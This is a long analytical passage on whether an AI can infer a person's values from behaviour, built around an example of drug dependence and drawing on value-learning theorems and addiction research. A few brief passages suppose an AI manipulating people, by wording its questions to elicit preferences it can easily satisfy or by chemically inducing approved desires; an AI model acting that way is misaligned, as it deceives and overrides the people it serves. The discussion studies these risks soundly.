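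Armstrong's model gives an answer to the dispute over whether present bias is a mistake or part of what the man wants. On this model, it is a mistake if he disowns it. The model still has to assume that people's own endorsement settles such questions, but many people would find that normative assumption easier to accept than a list of biases drawn up by someone else.

Letting the person's own judgements decide would also exclude some absurd reward functions. An AI that tries to explain everything a smoker does as the pursuit of reward may infer that the reward he gets from smoking depends on the position of Venus. The smoker would immediately deny that he cares where Venus is.

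People also have preferences about their meta-preferences. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. On hearing that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would not want their choices to depend on options they do not take. But a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks the same rule, and he would stand by his choice. He has a third-order preference for putting manners above the rule.

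Armstrong considers weighing preferences of different orders against each other, but sees no clear way to do it. He assumes instead that higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questions why second-order desires should decide. He argues that they are still desires, so they only add to the number of competing desires. Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins, and a person might care just as little about which of his second-order desires does. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress to ever higher orders of desire by saying that no further question arises once someone commits himself decisively to a desire, but Watson thinks this is arbitrary.

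Watson himself thinks that a person's values have authority over his desires. He describes these values as the aims and principles that the person, when calm and not deceiving himself, would say define a good life. This seems more promising than ranking desires by their order. A man's vague wish to be more spontaneous is of a higher order than his love for his daughter, and a machine that always gave priority to higher-order desires would serve him badly.

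### Two statements added to the record

Suppose the man in the ten-day record said on day 2, "I don't want to become someone who needs this," and on day 8, "I'm glad I started."

We can take the conditional reward from the rational view as his revealed preferences, so the drug was worth −1.10 to him before he was dependent and, say, 3 afterwards.

On day 2 he disowned the need for the drug. If the AI therefore treats dependence as a factor he doesn't endorse, the bias term has to cancel everything dependence added, which is 3 − (−1.10) = 4.10, and the corrected value is −1.10 throughout. His statement on day 8 disowned nothing, and if the AI reads it as approval of what he now wants, the bias term is zero and the value stays at 3.

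| Statements the AI uses | Bias term | Value of the drug once he is dependent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Day 2 only | −4.10 | −1.10 |
| Day 8 only | 0 | 3 |
| Both, with equal weight | −2.05 | 0.95 |

Armstrong's rule about higher orders doesn't settle which of the two statements should count if both are second-order. Averaging their two values gives 0.95, which is close to the 0.85 from the simplest model and describes the man no better.

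But these statements may not conflict. He may be glad he started because he made friends at the party, and still hate waking up with a craving. In that case he is an unwilling addict, and the bias term should be −4.10. An AI could find out by asking whether he would take the painless cure.

The day 2 statement is also ambiguous about the first dose. He said he did not want to need the drug, but he may have thought a good enough party would be worth it. If his meta-preference overrides every first-order preference, the dose was a mistake however good the party was. If it is one consideration among others, its size matters. Suppose the other harms of dependence come to 2.5 and his dislike of needing the drug adds m, so the total loss L is 2.5 + m. Starting was a mistake if L is more than the pleasure of 3, which happens when m is above 0.5. If he weighed everything correctly and still started,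 m was at most 0.5. But if his wish not to need the drug had no influence on him at the party, m could be any size.

Armstrong suggests that the AI should learn from data it cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the last year. It would then estimate his past reward function, not his current one. This removes one motive for manipulating him, but not the effects of the drug. An AI that arrives on day 3 has only the day 2 statement, and one that arrives on day 11 has both statements. If it arrives a little over a year later, the last year's data no longer include day 2 and come entirely from a dependent man.

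### The drug may change meta-preferences too

The drug may have caused the day 8 statement as well as the craving. Frankfurt's account does not guard against this, because he places no essential restriction on how people form their second-order volitions. He considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. A machine that relied on approval in this sense could inject someone with a drug that made him want heroin and also made him pleased to want it.

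Watson offers the best reply. He notes that a desire, or the conditions in which it arises, such as being drunk, can temporarily influence a person's judgement of what is worthwhile. We can compare the person's judgement during the episode with his judgement before and after it. Someone who thinks another drink is a good idea only when he is drunk does not really value it. This test suits cravings that come and go, and researchers have measured how users' answers differ when they are craving and when they are not.

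Watson's test works less well for the man in the record because his dependence is permanent, so he can't look back on it after it ends. He may still have cool moments between doses. If he says in those moments, year after year, that he is glad to be as he is, the test gives no reason to dismiss his judgement.

A stricter reply is to count only what he thought before the drug. This would protect him from a drug that corrupts his judgement, but it means judging his life by his original values instead of his present ones. His own judgement cannot justify that choice, because it has changed since day 2.

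He could have said on day 2, "If I start, don't believe me when I say I'm glad." That is a preference about which of his later meta-preferences should count, so Armstrong's rule would let it override the day 8 statement. A machine would have good reason to respect it. But few people leave such instructions, and on day 8 he could give the opposite instruction at the same level.

### How questions shape the answers

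People have not formed opinions about most of their preferences, so an AI would often have to ask. Armstrong suggests using the meta-preferences that a person would have endorsed during the past year if someone had asked. He recognizes that this brings back the danger of manipulation, because the AI can influence the answers by choosing its questions. For example, the man may say no both when the AI asks whether he wants to depend on a chemical and when it asks whether he wants to lose the thing that gets him through the evening.

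Gorman and Armstrong (2022) point out that irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can alter what people choose. There is little reason to expect people's statements about their preferences to be more stable. An AI that earns more reward for satisfying the preferences it finds would also have an incentive to ask questions that lead people to report preferences it can easily satisfy.

One remedy is for someone other than the AI to fix the questions in advance, word each one in several ways, and keep only the answers that stay the same across wordings. In the comments on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reader suggests another, which is for the system to look for cases where its candidate interpretations conflict and ask about those. The painless cure is such a case for the man, because it separates being glad of the party from being glad to need the drug.

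The post's writer replies that people cannot reliably tell an AI what they value through text, even with prompting. The post itself objects that people often state principles for reasoning about preferences that would be disastrous if an AI implemented them. This objection concerns a later version of Armstrong's proposal, in which the AI sorts simple preferences by level and combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level. A bad principle near the top would then affect everything below it. For example, someone who says that only his reasoned desires should count excludes his hunger and most of his affection for his friends.

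This is a serious problem for a system that asks people for general principles, but less so for a question like the one about the cure, which the man can understand and has reason to think about carefully.

### Changes that people later welcome

Some people resist a change beforehand and are right to be glad of it afterwards. A young man may dread becoming someone who would rather stay at home with a baby than go out, and ten years later not want his old life back. Someone with depression may not want to be a person who relies on pills, but take them anyway and recover. He could use the same words as the man in the record, both before and after. A machine that considered only what they said beforehand would have discouraged both of them from changes that did them good.

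Armstrong's post *conditional meta preferences* suggests a reply. He says that many meta-preferences are conditional, such as wanting to believe a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it. The young man's dread may have had an unspoken condition of this kind, so that he would have accepted the change if it came through loving a child. A machine could then respect what he said at the time and still accept what he says now.

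But the machine would have to know the conditions, which people rarely state. It could not assume that people reject every change caused by a chemical, because that would rule out the pills. People also set conditions that don't show whether a change is good. Armstrong imagines someone who wants to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of their social group turned against it.

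Parfit has a test that does not depend on such conditions. He imagines choosing between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*, when he would not regret either choice. If the absence of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He therefore compares how glad he would be after each evening. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening.

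This test compares the man's "I'm glad I started" with how glad he would have been on day 8 if he had never started, which nobody can observe. The comparison also needs a common scale for the gladness of a dependent man and of a man who has never taken the drug. Taylor's objection to the heroin model was that behaviour does not supply such a scale. Without one, a drug that only made people feel everything more strongly might pass the test.

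We may also need a standard beyond a person's preferences to say that he is right to welcome a change. Parfit describes Objective List Theories, according to which some things, such as knowledge and the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. An observer could probably use such a list to distinguish the pills from the heroin, but he would then be deciding by the list and treating the person's own judgements only as evidence.

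## What behaviour alone cannot decide

Every reading of the ten-day record has relied on an assumption from outside it, either about how well the man plans or about which of his judgements count. Most of the formal results suggest that a longer record would not remove the need for such assumptions, since even an observer who could predict the man perfectly would not know from that alone what he values.

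### The agent with three buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines a simple agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn, and each time the outsider presses X, H switches to its other button. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. An observer who has read this program has nothing more to learn about H.

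Armstrong suggests three natural reward functions for H. Under R(0), which counts presses of B(0), X is like coercive brain surgery that makes H act against its values. Under R(1), which counts presses of B(1), H wanted B(1) all along, and X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Under R(2), which counts presses of B(0) until X is pressed and presses of B(1) afterwards, X changes what gives H pleasure, and H is rational throughout.

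Suppose H runs for ten turns, and a machine that wants to help it controls X. The total reward for H is then:

| Reward function | Machine never presses X | Presses X after turn 3 | Presses X before turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| R(1) | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| R(2) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Whether the machine should leave X alone, press it at once, or be indifferent depends on the reward function, and H's program doesn't help the machine choose.

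If X is the first dose, R(0) corresponds to the view that the drug overwrote the man's values, and R(2) corresponds to the conditional reward. People rarely apply R(1) to heroin, but someone whose anxiety had always kept him at home might well apply it to a drug that cured the anxiety.

The man took the first dose himself, whereas H cannot press X. His choice is evidence about his values, but only given some assumption about how well he was choosing. Unlike the man, H can be changed back by a second press of X, but all three reward functions still fit H afterwards. Similarly, a cure that returned the man to abstaining would not by itself show which of his two conditions expressed his values.

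### Why simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the argument general. They represent a person as a planner p and a reward function R, as Armstrong did in the feast example. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

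Every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove this, take any R and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The man's policy is to abstain on ordinary days, take the drug at a party, and take it daily once he is dependent. If his planner always produces this policy, he could love the drug, hate it, or care only about something unrelated to it.

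A machine that does not know the reward function cannot guarantee low regret either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose it chooses between two actions once a day for ten days, with rewards between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 20. Tossing a coin every day limits the expected regret to 10, and no policy can guarantee less.

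Of course, nobody believes in a planner that ignores what the person wants. The usual way to exclude such explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. One might expect the absurd pairs to need long programs, but these three are among the simplest:

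- The indifferent planner with a reward of 0 for everything. The man wants nothing and just behaves as he does.
- The greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The man wants to do exactly what he does, at every moment.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed. The man always does what he hates most.

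A program that contains the simplest compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can then build any of the three degenerate pairs from the policy, and the length of those lines is the same for every person. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take a thousand, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,001,000 bits.

A similar step turns any reasonable pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Suppose the man dreads dependence and gave in at the party because of present bias. The reversed pair describes a man who longs for dependence but plans against his own wishes, and so stays away from the drug for three days. It fits his behaviour equally well, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. A machine that chose the wrong pair would work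 against everything he wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge a gap in their proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for the reasonable pair. They therefore assume a language that can briefly express steps like reversing a sign. This assumption seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the right answer would need to know it already.

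They also claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they argue for this without proving it. A reasonable pair has to include all human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between people and cultures, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. This suggests that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy does not, though it is hard to be sure about the shortest program for anything so complicated.

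The argument matters for inferring preferences even though the same trick works on physics. With a few extra lines, someone could write "laws" that produce the history of the universe from any starting conditions at all, but physicists can ignore those laws because they make the same predictions as the usual ones. A machine built to help the man needs his reward function as well as predictions of what he will do, and pairs that predict the same behaviour can imply opposite ways of helping him.

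The ambiguity is also worse than the degeneracy Ng and Russell described. If we know the planner, watching a person in varied environments can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a 2022 proof that enough variety lets a learned reward carry over to new environments even if the observer has not fully identified it. If we don't know the planner, more environments don't help, because every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts everything the man would do in them.

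Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of learning values. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine could use the same assumptions if someone worked out what they are. The theorem still holds, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it in arguing that methods based only on behaviour need strong assumptions about how values lead to actions.

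### Knowing the bias is not enough

Suppose we assume that the man has present bias, and we somehow know exactly how much weight he gives the future. Skalse and Abate prove that knowing this weight does not, in general, solve the problem. It would let us calculate the later loss in the ten-day record, where his choices revealed only the product of the weight and the loss.

They use the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the later benefits are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. A woman who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 gives half weight to rewards one step away and a third to rewards two steps away. Before she joins, buying and then exercising is worth

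−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

A naive agent buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one foresees that she wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, who keeps to the plan that looked best at the start and so exercises. All three would act the same with exponential discounting. With any other kind of discounting, somebody has to decide which agent counts as acting well.

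If the woman chooses noisily, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values to her at that moment. An observer with unlimited data who knows her discounting and her noise level can therefore work out these differences. For naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can learn this much and no more. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour whenever

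Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the value the agent puts on action a in state s, and Φ(s) is any number that depends only on the state.

This ambiguity looks harmless, but it can conceal what someone cares about most. Compare the naive woman with another who likes buying memberships, slightly dislikes exercise, and cares nothing about the benefits:

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
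|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the time | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the time | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if she joins and exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she joins and goes home | −1 | 1 |

With α = 1, both women buy a membership 73 per cent of the time and, once they have one, exercise 27 per cent of the time. An observer who watched them only at this gym could never tell them apart. But a machine that gave their later rewards full weight should encourage one of them to exercise and let the other go home.

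The same thing can happen with the drug. The observer in the ten-day example knows that a first dose gives a pleasure of 2 or 3, but a real observer would not. Suppose again that b = 0.5 and L = 5, so that starting is worth 0.5 to the man at the party and −0.5 on an ordinary day. A second man might lose nothing by becoming dependent, and get a pleasure of 0.5 from a first dose at a party and −0.5 on an ordinary day. Before the first dose, both men would make each choice with the same probability. But by their own values, with no discounting, starting at the party leaves the first man worse off by 2 and the second better off by 0.5.

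Asking them in advance might help. If each had to decide on day 1 whether to take the drug at the party, the man with the later loss would value it at −1, as before, and the other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But this test assumes that the dose and its consequences are worth the same to a man whether or not he committed beforehand. Skalse and Abate place no such restriction on reward functions, and without it the ambiguity returns.

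The result covers nearly every environment in which a person's actions affect what happens next. It applies when the machine discounts the next step differently from the person it observes, as it would if it were meant to correct his present bias. A machine built only to reproduce his choices in the same environment would not have this problem. The proofs also require every sequence of choices to end within a fixed number of steps, a condition that both the ten days and a human life meet.

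### Someone who is still learning

The man's behaviour could mean that the drug overwrote his preferences or that he was finding out what he liked. In the second case, he stayed away from the drug at first because he knew little about it, tried it at the party, and carried on because it was good. His later choices would then be the best evidence of his values, but if the drug overwrote his preferences, they are worthless as evidence.

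Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. The learner experiences the reward of each choice, but the observer sees only the choices. One way to model the learner is to assume that he has "no regret". Regret is how much more reward the best policy would have earned over the whole period than the learner did. The total may keep growing, but the average per day must fall towards zero. For example, total regret might be 10 after 100 days and 100 after 10,000 days, so that the daily average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

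The observer can learn what is best for such a person by guessing that the best action is whatever the person did last. Each day's guess is as good as the person's choice the day before, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's regret. If there are several states, the observer guesses the person's last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

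But the observer cannot learn how much he values anything. Suppose he always chooses the first of two actions. They might be worth 1 and 0 to him, or both worth 1/2, and he has no regret in either case. Any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of these possibilities, so the observer's total error can grow in proportion to time. This would be a serious limitation with the drug-taker, because a machine needs to know how much he values the drug and his job to decide whether he should risk his job for the drug.

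Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses noisily and whose estimates of his own rewards become accurate over time. The observer can then infer how much the learner values each action from how often he takes it, if the learner has tried every action and the observer knows α. If the learner's errors shrink fast enough, the observer's do too. Applying this method to the ten-day record, ignoring dependence, gives the drug a value ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than abstaining, the same as in the simplest model.

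A drug that does permanent harm does not fit these assumptions. Suppose that, by his original values, the man loses 0.5 every day after the first dose. After a year he has lost 361 × 0.5 = 180.5 and gained 3 from the party, so his regret is 177.5. That is 0.49 a day, and the average keeps rising towards 0.5. After one bad choice, his regret grows linearly even if every later choice is the best one available, so he is not a no-regret learner.

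Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy replayed from the beginning, under which he never takes the drug. A more forgiving measure would keep his history fixed and compare his later choices with the best ones available from that point. He might do well on that measure, but an observer who relied on it would learn what is best for him once he is dependent, not whether he should have become dependent.

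If the harm has a finite total, as in the original example, the man does qualify. With L = 5, his regret is 2 and never increases. But the observer will guess that a man who is not yet dependent should take the drug, because that is what he did when he was last in that state. The theorem allows this error because a single mistake does not change a long-run average, but that average is the wrong measure for someone who can make the mistake only once.

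The results about the noisy learner have a similar weakness. They give less weight to errors about states the learner has rarely been in. The man was in the non-dependent state for four days, so after a year an error about his values in that state has a weight of only √(4/364), or about 0.1. Assuming that his estimates become accurate also means assuming that his later choices reflect his true values, which is false on the overwriting view.

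### Snapshots and predictions

Real data are much worse than the theorems assume. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most large datasets contain short snapshots of many people, while learning about long-term plans requires a long record of the same person. In their example, a 2-point rise in a candidate's support in an election poll could mean that 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or that 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched away.

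Suppose a survey contacts 1,000 people once each and finds that 700 took a drug that day. All 1,000 could be like the man in the ten-day record, at various points in his ten days. Or 700 may have always taken the drug and the other 300 may never want to. The drug has changed everyone who took it in the first case, but may have changed nobody in the second. Following a few people through their first dose would show which is true.

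Rohin Shah, who introduced the post, correctly notes that this difficulty would disappear if the observer had each person's entire policy, but Mindermann and Armstrong's problem would remain. Existing long records also have systematic gaps. Internet companies follow some people for years but mostly record their online activity, so the data might include the man's searches for clinics but not the party.

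Accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct account of values either, as Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 boring days showed. Over a year of the man's life, the theory that he likes the drug and will take it every day is wrong on only three days, which makes it 99.2 per cent accurate. A theory that correctly describes his values but wrongly predicts what he does on four days will score lower, so a system that chooses between the two by accuracy will pick the wrong one.

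One reply is that a correct theory should predict better once we look at details, such as whether he hides the drug from his family. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguistic theory implies that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated text as a plain sequence. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to a person's values. For the man, these might include whether he takes a first dose and whether he accepts a painless cure. This seems a good idea, but someone has to decide which predictions matter, and measuring overall accuracy doesn't show which ones do.

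### How much does an imperfect model matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached more hopeful conclusions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Since no model of how people choose will ever be perfect, they asked whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or disastrously wrong ones.

Hong and colleagues show that when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a brake, one can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it makes the person behave oddly at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, and they doubt that this would occur in practice.

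Under some conditions they can rule it out:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)]

θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the observer's estimates of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if the model is exactly right. If a better model halves the divergence, it also halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

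The formula requires that the data single out one reward function and that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues explain the second requirement roughly as a rule that once an action has become less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems break this rule.

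In their simulations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward, whether the agents were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the real players, its estimate of the pad's location became more accurate.

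This is encouraging, but the only unknown "value" in the game was the position of the pad, and no player came to want a different one halfway down. The general limits can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.9, this comes to 360. A model within that limit could still treat what the person actually does as practically impossible. The simulations are better grounds for optimism than this formula.

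The guarantee does not cover a drug that overwrites values. If the man takes the drug no matter what he originally valued, the probability of taking it does not vary with the reward parameters, so no positive c satisfies the condition.

The observer thought that the drug controlled the man on 90 per cent of days, when it controlled him completely. That model diverges from the truth by no more than about 0.07 a day, yet a year of daily use was enough to mislead the observer about the man's original values. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their result when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

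The guarantee is more plausible for the man's choices before he became dependent, since those still responded to his values even if he had present bias, but there are only four such choices.

### Learning one value from another

An observer can also infer what a person wants from what it knows about their other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this is how people understand each other. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's presumed interest in staying healthy, not from the cousin's behaviour.

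He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. If a woman values avoiding flu at 100 and thinks a vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the vaccine is worth 20 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. A standard reward function can record that she values the vaccine but not that she values it because of the flu.

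This could help an observer estimate the later loss L without relying on the man's choices about the drug. Suppose his other choices show that keeping his job is worth 10 to him, and he believes that dependence would raise his risk of losing it from 10 to 50 per cent. Dependence would then reduce the expected value of his job to him by 4. If it brings no offsetting benefit, L is at least 4. That is more than the pleasure of 3, so the first dose was a mistake, which the ten-day record alone could not establish.

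The estimate still depends on normative assumptions. The observer has to infer the value of the job from the man's behaviour by assuming that he generally acts to get what he wants. Consistency between his values cannot replace this assumption, because de Font-Reaulx's formula still holds if we reverse the sign of every value. A man who wants to lose his job and ruin his health can therefore be consistent too.

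De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless. The man may have had a similar false belief about dependence. If he thought dependence would not affect his job, the formula gives a low L based on his beliefs, and the observer has to decide whether to use those beliefs or the truth.

The theory gives each person a single set of values and does not deal with a one-way change from one set to another. If dependence made the man stop caring about his job, his later values could fit together as well as his earlier ones did, and the formula would give no reason to prefer either set. But suppose that on day 8 he is still working hard to keep the job, knows he will probably lose it if he takes the drug, and takes it anyway. His drug-taking then fits badly with the rest of what he wants, which gives the observer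 some reason to attribute it to a fault in his planner rather than to his values.

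## What evidence from drug users and other habits can add

Research on real drug users can supply some of the information missing from the ten-day record, such as how often dependence is permanent, how well people foresee it, and whether users would stop themselves if given the means. The impossibility theorems still apply, so each finding favours one reading of the record only if we also assume something about what counts as a person's values.

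### Soldiers who came home

In 1971, two US congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 per cent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's drug adviser commissioned the epidemiologist Lee Robins to find out what became of the men. Hall and Weier (2016) describe her design in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. She took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. Her team interviewed 95 per cent of them 8 to 12 months later and checked their answers against urine tests and army records.

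In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used enough to suffer withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. Back in the United States, 10 per cent used heroin and just under 1 per cent became addicted again. Even if everyone who became addicted again came from the dependent 20 per cent, only about one in twenty of the dependent men relapsed in the first year. Over three years, 5 per cent of the veterans were addicted at some point, which could be as many as a quarter of those who had been dependent, though only 2 per cent were addicted at the end.

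The change was reversible for most of these men, so a model in which heroin permanently replaces its users' values is wrong about them. Someone who had observed them only in Vietnam would have predicted years of heroin use.

It is harder to say why the veterans stopped. In Vietnam, a day's supply of nearly pure heroin cost about $6, while at home a single bag of 10 per cent purity cost $20. Becker and Murphy could say that the men's tastes stayed the same and the price went up. Most of the veterans said that heroin was easy to get at home, and that they avoided it for fear of addiction, illness, arrest and the disapproval of family and friends. Someone who favours the theory of cues would emphasise that the men had also left behind every place where they used to take it. An article on Points, a site about the history of alcohol and drugs, credits early treatment and a change of surroundings.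 All these things changed at once, so Robins's results cannot separate their effects. Hall and Weier complain that people have cited the study for and against very different theories of addiction.

Many of the soldiers may also have been less dependent than the man in the ten-day record. Most soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam took it less often than daily and for less than a year, and only 9 per cent usually injected it. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American heroin patients.

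Three years after coming home, more than a third of the veterans had a serious problem with alcohol, and it was most common among those who had used heroin. An observer who recorded only heroin would have concluded that these men were back to normal. Some of them were, in the sense that they had been heavy drinkers before they went to Vietnam.

### How many people recover

Robins studied an unusual group in an unusual war, whereas *Probability and predictors of remission* (Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues, 2010) uses a national survey of more than 42,000 people in the United States from 2001–2002. It estimates how likely people are to recover from dependence on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine. Interviewers asked participants about symptoms throughout their lives, and people counted as in remission if they had once been dependent but had not met the criteria for dependence for at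 least a year.

The psychologist Gene Heyman plotted these results against the time since dependence began. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, found that a roughly constant proportion of the remaining users stopped each year, so we can calculate the yearly chance from the time it took half of them to stop:

| Drug | Time for half to stop | Chance of stopping in a given year | Long-term users |
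|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | About 5% still dependent well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 11% | About 8% still heavy users well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | Over 15% still heavy drinkers well into their 60s |

Dependence on illegal drugs typically begins at about 20, so most of these users had stopped by 30. Few had professional help. Only 16 per cent of people who were dependent when surveyed were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. In other studies, people who quit mentioned money, the law and the respect of their families.

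The constant rate is a problem for Redish's model, in which every dose raises the learned value of the drug. On that model, someone who has used cocaine for ten years should find it harder to stop than someone who has used it for two. Heyman found no such difference, and he cites a long-term study of heroin addicts with the same result. The harms of addiction may grow over the years and cancel out the effect, but there is no obvious reason why the two should balance so closely.

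The last column suggests that a minority of users are less likely to stop than the rest. If 16 per cent of the remaining cocaine users stopped every year, only about 1 per cent would still be dependent after 25 years, but Heyman reports about 5 per cent.

One objection to such surveys is that they miss the heaviest users, who may be homeless, refuse to take part, or be dead. Heyman replies that there are probably too few missing or dead addicts to change the overall trend, and that recovery after the age of 30 is fairly stable. He also argues that the older picture of addiction as a lifelong disease came from an equally biased source. Until the mid-1970s, almost all research followed people who had been in treatment, often in prison hospitals. These patients tended to be unmarried, with poor work histories and long arrest records. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* gives figures for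 such patients. In one study, 19 per cent of 108 former patients had been abstinent for at least three years, and in another, 40 per cent of 100 had managed this 20 years after leaving hospital.

Heyman's reply is less convincing for alcohol. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* followed a Swedish community from 1947 to 1997. Of 312 men with an alcohol disorder, 64 (21 per cent) recovered and 160 died. Among those who were dependent, the recovery rate was 16 per cent. If researchers had interviewed only the men still alive at the end, the overall rate could have looked as high as 44 per cent.

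Dependence isn't always permanent, even by the most pessimistic of these figures. It may still be permanent for many people, and an observer who meets a new user can't tell which group that user belongs to.

Recovery from dependence also need not restore a person's original values. Some of Heyman's former addicts stopped to be better parents, but at 20 they may not have had or wanted children. A man who quits for his daughter's sake may be acting on a third set of values rather than those he had before the drug. Mental health does not always return to normal either. According to *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?*, a Canadian study, 72 per cent of people who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission, but only 43 per cent of the whole group had good mental health overall, compared with 74 per cent of other Canadians. Some of that gap may have existed before they used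 cannabis, since they also had more difficult childhoods.

### Forecasting a craving

On the rational view, the man must have known on day 4 roughly what dependence would be like. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues tested similar foresight in people who already knew heroin well (Badger and others, 2007; summarised in Jarrett, 2007, *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*). For eight weeks, 13 abstinent heroin addicts took buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin. They made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose, and would receive whichever they chose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

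Sometimes they chose just before taking their regular dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just afterwards. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $60 before the regular dose and $35 after it.

In both cases the participants were choosing for the same kind of day, when they could expect to be short of the drug. Someone who plans as Becker and Murphy describe should therefore give about the same answer each time. A defender of the rational view could say that a bad craving today is evidence of a bad craving next week, but people who have used heroin for years should learn little from one more craving.

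The participants valued the extra dose at $75 when they were craving and could have it at once, so $35 was a much worse forecast than $60 of what they would pay when the time came. Whether $35 was also a worse judgement of what the dose was worth depends on a normative assumption. Someone who thinks that craving distorts judgement could say that $35 was the sensible price and that the participants were wrong to pay more.

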